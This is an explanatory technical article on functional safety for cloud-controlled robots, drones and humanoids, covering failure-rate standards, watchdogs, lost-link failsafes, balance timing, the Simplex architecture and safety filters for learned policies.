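Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when someone needs it. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery, defines performance levels from a to e. Their upper limits mostly line up:

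| Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | One failure in | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11 years | SIL 1 | b |
| 0.000001 | 114 years | SIL 2 | d |
| 0.0000001 | 1,140 years | SIL 3 | e |
| 0.00000001 | 11,400 years | SIL 4 | none |

These times apply to a single function. A factory with 1,000 functions, each only just meeting the SIL 2 limit, could expect a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

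SIL 3 allows 100 dangerous failures per billion hours for the whole chain from sensor to motor, so engineers add up the failure rates of its parts. If the light curtain contributes 10 and the output module and drives together contribute 20, 70 remain for the other parts. Safety messages are normally allowed up to 1 per cent of the limit, or 1 failure per billion hours. CODESYS gives its virtual controller, which runs on the server, a rate of 0.1, lower than that of any other part of the chain in this example.

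ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger and a protective stop that devices such as light curtains trigger. The emergency stop must cut the motors' power, either at once (category 0) or after the robot has braked under control (category 1). A protective stop may leave the power on if a safety function checks that the robot stays still (category 2). The 2011 edition required performance level d for safety functions by default, while the 2025 edition specifies a level for each function. These requirements concern how the stop works and how reliable it is, so the controller can run on a server as long as the whole chain meets them.

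### The same outage with and without a local stop

Availability is the share of time a service is working, while the safety limits apply to how often dangerous failures occur. A service with 99.99 per cent availability might fail once a year for 53 minutes or 53 times for one minute each. If a missing answer were dangerous in itself, the second service would fail dangerously 53 times as often as the first, and even the first would do so 114 times as often as SIL 2 allows.

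The two spot servers in the FogROS2-FT example were down at the same time about once every 350 hours. That is nearly 3,000 times the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the servers failed independently, it would take five to meet the limit. But if only 5 per cent of each server's failures also took down all the others, the robot would lose all its servers at once about every 300 hours, however many the operator added.

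With a watchdog and a local stop, outages of the same two servers would halt the robot about 25 times a year, for roughly four hours in total. The outages would reduce production, but they would endanger someone only if the local stop also failed. The operator can then choose the number of replicas by comparing the cost of servers with the cost of lost production.

A local stop keeps a robot safe on an unreliable network, but the robot may stop too often to be useful. According to TÜV SÜD, PROFIsafe works over any network. Suppose a robot receives 100 safety messages a second, and one in 100,000 arrives so late that the watchdog expires. The robot then stops 3.6 times an hour, and after each communication fault a person normally has to confirm the restart. A P99 latency within the limit would be far from sufficient, because it still allows one message in 100 to arrive late. With the delays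 that FogROS2-PLR measured on two mobile networks, a robot with a 20-millisecond watchdog would hardly move.

Audi therefore spends heavily on avoiding lost messages. Humphrey describes a protocol that, like FogROS2-PLR, sends every message over two separate networks at once.

It is harder to keep the cells running when a whole data centre fails. VMware, which supplies the server software, says Audi can switch to a second site within minutes. Watchdogs expire within a fraction of a second, so all the cells that depend on the failed site would stop before the switch was complete. Humphrey acknowledges that putting many controllers on shared servers lets a single failure affect more machines. If a plant makes 480 bodies a day, one every three minutes, a ten-minute outage loses three or four bodies of production, plus whatever would have been made while the cells restart. The robots would stop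 inside their fences, so they would not block a road as the taxis in Wuhan did.

Licensing can also create a single point of failure. The CODESYS controller gets its licence from a licence server and runs for only two hours without a licence. If one server supplies a whole plant, its failure might stop every cell two hours later. CODESYS allows the licence server to run on the same machine as the controllers, which limits how many cells a failure can stop.

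### Why a controller with state is harder to copy

A grasp planner can start on a new server without any data from earlier requests, but a factory controller needs a record of what has already happened. If somebody has pressed the emergency stop, the cell must stay stopped until a person resets it. If a robot has completed 12 of 20 welds, a replacement controller must continue from the 13th.

A controller that has lost its safety records can default to starting with everything stopped and requiring a reset. The CODESYS safety controller cannot keep data through a restart, so its program has to work this way. Lost production records have no such simple default, because a robot that starts again at the first weld may damage the car body, and one that skips ahead may leave the body too weak.

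In *Persistent Fault-tolerant Storage at the Fog Layer*, Bakhshi Valojerdi (2021) studied a robot application on small servers near the machines and found that the lack of lasting storage was a major obstacle to running control programs there. Her solution stores the records on several servers, separately from the control program, and uses a consensus protocol to keep the copies identical. She checked the design with UPPAAL, which examines a mathematical model of a system for possible errors.

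Waiting for the other servers to confirm each change takes time. Between two data centres 13 kilometres apart, the signal's round trip alone takes 0.13 milliseconds. Between the two coasts of the United States it would take tens of milliseconds, longer than the one-millisecond cycle that Siemens' *Virtual PLC S7-1500V* gives for exchanging data with machines. The controller could send its command first and copy the record to the other servers afterwards, but if it failed in between, its replacement would have no record of the last command and might make the robot repeat the step.

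The system also has to detect a failure before it can switch to another copy. In *Fault Tolerance in Real-Time Cloud Computing*, Abeni, Andreoli and colleagues note that the regular health checks of cloud platforms often take a second or more to detect one. They propose giving each step of a calculation its own deadline. If a step is late, the system assumes that its server has failed and repeats the step on another. Suppose a step normally takes 10 milliseconds, the system gives up on it after 15, and the result must arrive within 50. A second attempt can then finish about 25 milliseconds after the first began. If the step normally took 30 milliseconds, there would be no time to repeat it, and the system would have to run two copies from the start. To save computing, Abeni and colleagues want to run duplicate copies only when there is no time for a second attempt.

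A controller that answers late may still be working. If the connection between an active controller and its backup breaks, the backup cannot detect whether the active one has crashed or is still running. If the backup takes over while the other is still running, both may act as the active controller. One could send the left-hand robot into a shared work area while the other sends in the right-hand robot.

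A third server can prevent this by giving only one controller at a time permission to send commands. The active controller might have to renew its permission every 100 milliseconds and stop if it cannot. The third server gives the backup permission only after the old one has expired, with a margin for differences between the clocks. No controller is in charge during this wait, so the cell will stop unless the watchdog's timeout is longer than the wait. Lengthening the timeout from 20 to 130 milliseconds would move the light curtain back by another 35 centimetres under the earlier formula.

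Two controllers can share the decision to stop without agreeing on which of them is in charge. The robot can move only while both permit it, so either one can stop it. Under FogROS2-FT's first-answer rule, by contrast, one faulty server can set the robot in motion. The fail-safe input and output modules in TÜV SÜD's report have a similar two-channel structure inside. Requiring both permissions lowers availability. If each controller is down 0.01 per cent of the time, the robot stands still for about 0.02 per cent of the time.

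## Drones and walking robots, which cannot simply stop

When the safety controller for one of Audi's robot cells stops responding, equipment in the cell cuts the current to the robots' motors. Cutting the current would make a flying drone fall and a walking robot collapse. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, has a kill switch that stops all the motors at once, and *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* in its documentation warns that a drone in flight will then start to fall. The pilot can restart the motors by reversing the switch within five seconds, but the drone falls about 44 metres in the first three seconds, ignoring air resistance.

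Drones and walking robots must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, at least until they have landed, sat down or reached a stable stance. A watchdog can start this manoeuvre, but the robot needs working sensors, motors and software to complete it.

### How a drone reacts to a lost link

A drone can have several links, and PX4 treats the loss of each one differently. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives these defaults:

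| Link | What it carries | Time until PX4 treats it as lost | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The pilot's stick movements | 0.5 seconds | Return to the home position |
| Ground station | Monitoring data, flight plans and commands | 10 seconds | None |
| Offboard control | A stream of commands from another computer | 1 second | Switch to a mode in which a pilot steers |

For most faults, PX4 holds the drone's position for five seconds to give the operator time to notice and step in. When a drone loses its pilot's signal, it follows the last stick position for half a second, covering 5 metres if it is flying at 10 metres per second. It then holds its position and starts for home about 5.5 seconds after losing the signal.

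These defaults suit a drone with a pilot nearby. If a cloud program is flying the drone, there may be no pilot to take over, so the operator should choose another action for a lost offboard link. Doing nothing when the drone loses contact with the ground station can be reasonable, because a drone with its whole flight plan on board can finish the flight alone.

Each possible action has a drawback. Hovering drains the battery, so it only postpones the decision. Returning takes the drone over ground where conditions may have changed, and landing puts it on whatever is below. If two faults trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more drastic one. For example, it lands rather than returns, even over a busy road, where landing could be more dangerous.

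ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, checks for a regular "heartbeat" message from the ground station. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a drone that receives none for five seconds lands, returns or does nothing, depending on its settings. This protection stays inactive until a ground station has connected, so an operator who forgets to connect one before take-off flies without it.

### Losing satellite positioning as well

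To return home, a drone needs its position. When PX4 loses a reliable position and no pilot is in control, it tries three manoeuvres in turn, each of which needs less information:

| Manoeuvre | Position information it needs |
|---|---|
| Return | The drone's global position and the home position |
| Land | An estimate of the drone's local position |
| Descend | None |

Without satellite signals, the drone can estimate its position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation. According to ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, after about ten seconds the estimate drifts too far for the drone to hold its position. ArduPilot reacts after five seconds by landing or by holding its altitude so that a pilot can take over. Holding altitude is of little use if the pilot's link has failed too.

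A radio jammer can cut off a drone's network connection and its satellite positioning at the same time, a common-cause failure. A drone that descends without a position estimate drifts with the wind. Descending from 60 metres at one metre per second takes a minute, in which a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone up to 300 metres sideways. A downward-facing camera can limit this drift by measuring how the ground moves past, as long as the ground has enough visible detail.

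### What aviation authorities require

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others in the air and on the ground. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the manoeuvre. Predictability matters because air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the drone's way. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can report a lost link to controllers with the code 7400.

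Many countries approve more complex flights with a method called SORA, which sets boundaries around the planned flight. PX4 has two virtual fences modelled on these boundaries. A drone that crosses the inner fence might hold its position or return. If it crosses the outer fence, it typically ends the flight at once, for example by stopping its motors and releasing a parachute. A deliberate fall can be safer than flying on, because the drone may otherwise reach a place with more people.

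Such a procedure failed in July 2019, when an Alauda Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram unmanned demonstrator for a racing aircraft, lost its control link during a display at Goodwood in southern England. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the operator pressed the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. A kill command is a poor defence against a radio failure because, unlike an on-board watchdog, it depends on the radio link.

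### Why balance needs an on-board controller

A standing humanoid is like a pole balanced on its end. If it leans slightly, gravity makes it lean further, and the further it leans, the faster it tips. How fast this happens depends on the height h of its centre of mass and on gravity g:

τ = √(h/g)

With the centre of mass one metre above the ground, τ is 0.32 seconds. The robot can stop itself from falling by pressing down with the front of its foot, but only while

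x + vτ ≤ f

Here x is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the ankle, v is its forward speed and f is the distance from the ankle to the toes. If the sum is larger than f, the robot has to take a step.

Suppose f is 10 centimetres and a push sets the robot's body moving forward at 0.2 metres per second. The sum is then 6.4 centimetres. Until the robot reacts, the sum grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.32 seconds, so it reaches 10 centimetres after 0.14 seconds. The robot has to detect the push, calculate a response and press down with its toes within that time.

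A remote server would often be too slow. In the indoor test of FogROS2-PLR, with good reception and two links, the P99 latency was 160 milliseconds. If someone bumped the robot once a minute and its balance depended on that connection, at least one correction in 100 would come too late for the toes to restore its balance. The robot would then have to take a step about every 100 minutes, and stepping also requires fast calculation and a free place to put its foot. Walking leaves even less margin for delay than standing, because the body is already moving and the robot has to place each foot in time to keep from falling.

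### When an emergency stop causes a fall

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, makes a humanoid fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the original hazard. If a robot 1.7 metres tall tipped over like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). A robot whose legs folded would fall differently but could still land on someone next to it.

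According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the American company's humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. This created a new danger, because the intended safe response to a lost connection was dangerous for a robot that has to balance.

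Agility Robotics then moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so Digit now comes to a controlled halt, with its motors still powered, when it loses communication. The on-board controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. But a controlled stop requires working balance control. If the balance software or a leg motor has failed, the robot may fall anyway, and people are safe only if they are far enough away. Agility Robotics has therefore kept Digits at customers' sites behind barriers.

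In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. When someone comes close, the robot can stop or sit down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It detects people with an on-board Nvidia computer, so this function does not depend on a network. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is beside people.

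The robot has to react while a person is still some way off. Suppose it walks at one metre per second and takes one second to stop, covering half a metre. A person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres in that second. If the robot could still topple after stopping, people also need to stay outside its falling reach of 1.7 metres. It would then have to begin stopping when the person is 3.8 metres away, plus an allowance for detection time. Sitting down reduces the falling reach but takes longer.

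### The unfinished humanoid standard

Most existing robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable without power, according to IEEE (2025). The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, a stage it reached by June 2026. National standards bodies must still vote on a later draft before ISO can publish the standard. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard.

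The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover homes, flying robots or robots that a person steers continuously. A second part will deal with how companies install and use these robots. Until the first part is finished, a buyer cannot ask for a humanoid certified to it and has to judge each maker's safety case.

### The Simplex architecture

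A machine that cannot simply cut its power needs a fallback controller that engineers can trust. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture to provide one. It combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove or test thoroughly. A switch normally passes on the capable controller's commands. If those commands could lead to a state from which the simple controller cannot recover, the switch gives the simple controller control before the machine reaches that state.

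The recoverable set contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A state usually includes speed as well as position, so a drone 10 metres from a wall may be in the set if it is flying slowly but not if it is flying fast. The capable controller can issue any command while the machine is inside the set. Engineers have to prove only that the switch acts in time and that the simple controller works from every state in the set, not that the capable controller's decisions are good.

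This makes Simplex suitable for a robot with a large model in the cloud. The cloud model can be the capable controller, while the switch and the simple controller run on board.

### Why the switch must act earlier as delay grows

Take a drone flying straight at a wall. Its simple controller only brakes, with deceleration a. If it could brake immediately, the drone at speed v and distance x from the wall would be in the recoverable set when

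x ≥ v²/(2a)

As in the earlier stopping example, a delay T before the brakes take effect adds to this distance. The capable controller may also be accelerating towards the wall during the delay, perhaps because of an error. If its greatest acceleration is A, the drone needs

x ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the distance it covers during the delay. The last is the braking distance from its new, higher speed. For a drone at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3, the switch must act at these distances:

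| Delay | If the drone keeps its speed | If it accelerates during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 m | 10 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 11 m | 11.6 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 18.6 m |
| 1.3 seconds | 23 m | 34.9 m |

The longest delay is about equal to the P99 latency that FogROS2-PLR measured in a car with two mobile operators. If the switch were in the cloud and had that delay, the drone could not fly at 10 metres per second in a hall 30 metres long, although an on-board switch with a delay of 0.1 seconds would allow that speed in most of the hall.

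PX4 uses the same calculation for its inner fence. The gap between the two fences should be at least v²/(2a), with extra room for wind, position errors and the time the drone takes to reach full braking. A drone flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs a gap of at least 24 metres.

Battery charge can also be part of the state the switch needs, because a drone can return home only if it has enough energy left. PX4 offers a function that compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, plus a margin, and turns the drone back when the two are equal. But if the operator has not entered the battery's capacity and the battery does not report its remaining time, the function never triggers and gives no warning, and the drone appears to fly normally.

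### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because a monitor checks the system's behaviour during the flight. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to use it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully in advance. It allows several recovery functions, so a drone might first turn away from an obstacle and then, if that no longer works, land or release a parachute.

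The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. Here the human pilot is the capable but unreliable controller. This record is strong evidence that a simple recovery can work in real emergencies, but predicting a collision with the ground is much easier than predicting one with a person, because the ground does not move.

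### Filters for learned robot policies

A robot arm near an obstacle often needs only a small correction, and handing it over completely to another controller would interrupt its task. A safety filter therefore checks every command from the learned model and changes it as little as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the safety limit.

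In the simplest case, this number is the distance x to an obstacle, and the filter limits the arm's speed towards it to

v ≤ kx

With k at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The limit reaches zero at the obstacle. The rule does not limit movement away from the obstacle or past it at a constant distance. The developer must choose a k low enough for the arm's motors to slow down as fast as the rule requires.

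Such a filter can run on board even if the model runs in the cloud. When a robot receives a chunk of 50 movements, the filter can check each one against the latest sensor data just before the arm carries it out, so it can react to an obstacle that appeared after the model calculated the chunk.

AEGIS, published in 2025, adds this kind of filter to existing vision-language-action models. In simulated tasks with obstacles near the robot arm, the filter prevented many collisions and also raised the rate of completed tasks. Safety can make a robot more useful, since a collision can knock over the object it was supposed to pick up. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the filter has the obstacle's correct position and shape, and it covers only the hazards the developer has described. A filter against collisions, for example, would not stop an arm from tipping hot water over someone.

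### Sensors, false alarms and practice

A fallback controller needs its own source of information. If it uses the same camera as the main controller, dirt on the lens can disable both, so even a correct handover achieves little. A second satellite receiver helps only partly, because a disagreement between the two shows that there is an error but not which receiver is wrong. A false satellite signal could also cause the same error in both. The fallback should therefore use different sensors where possible, or a manoeuvre that needs very little information, such as PX4's descent.

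Caution also has drawbacks. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports the objection that a robot which must never touch anything cannot do much useful work. Drone developers had a similar concern about false alarms. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, Mackay (2014) worried that disconnecting a ground station the pilot was not using would make a drone return or land unexpectedly. A longer timeout reduces such false alarms, but the drone then flies further before it reacts. How long it can safely wait depends on the recoverable set. A drone can wait ten seconds for its link to return if it is high above an empty field, but less than one second if it is flying towards a wall.

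Finally, a fallback controller may run for the first time in a real emergency, and a wrong setting or an outdated home position can go unnoticed for years. PX4 provides a simulation that shows how the drone would react to combinations of faults, but it does not test the real sensors, motors or battery. Operators can test the controller on real hardware by using it for ordinary landings, or by having a humanoid sit down under its control at the end of each shift.

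If n independent trials of the fallback all succeed, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 landings without a failure, that limit is about 1 per cent for landings like these. If all 300 took place in calm weather with good satellite reception, they provide little evidence about a landing in strong wind without a position estimate. The operator needs to test that case separately, over ground where a failed landing cannot hurt anyone.
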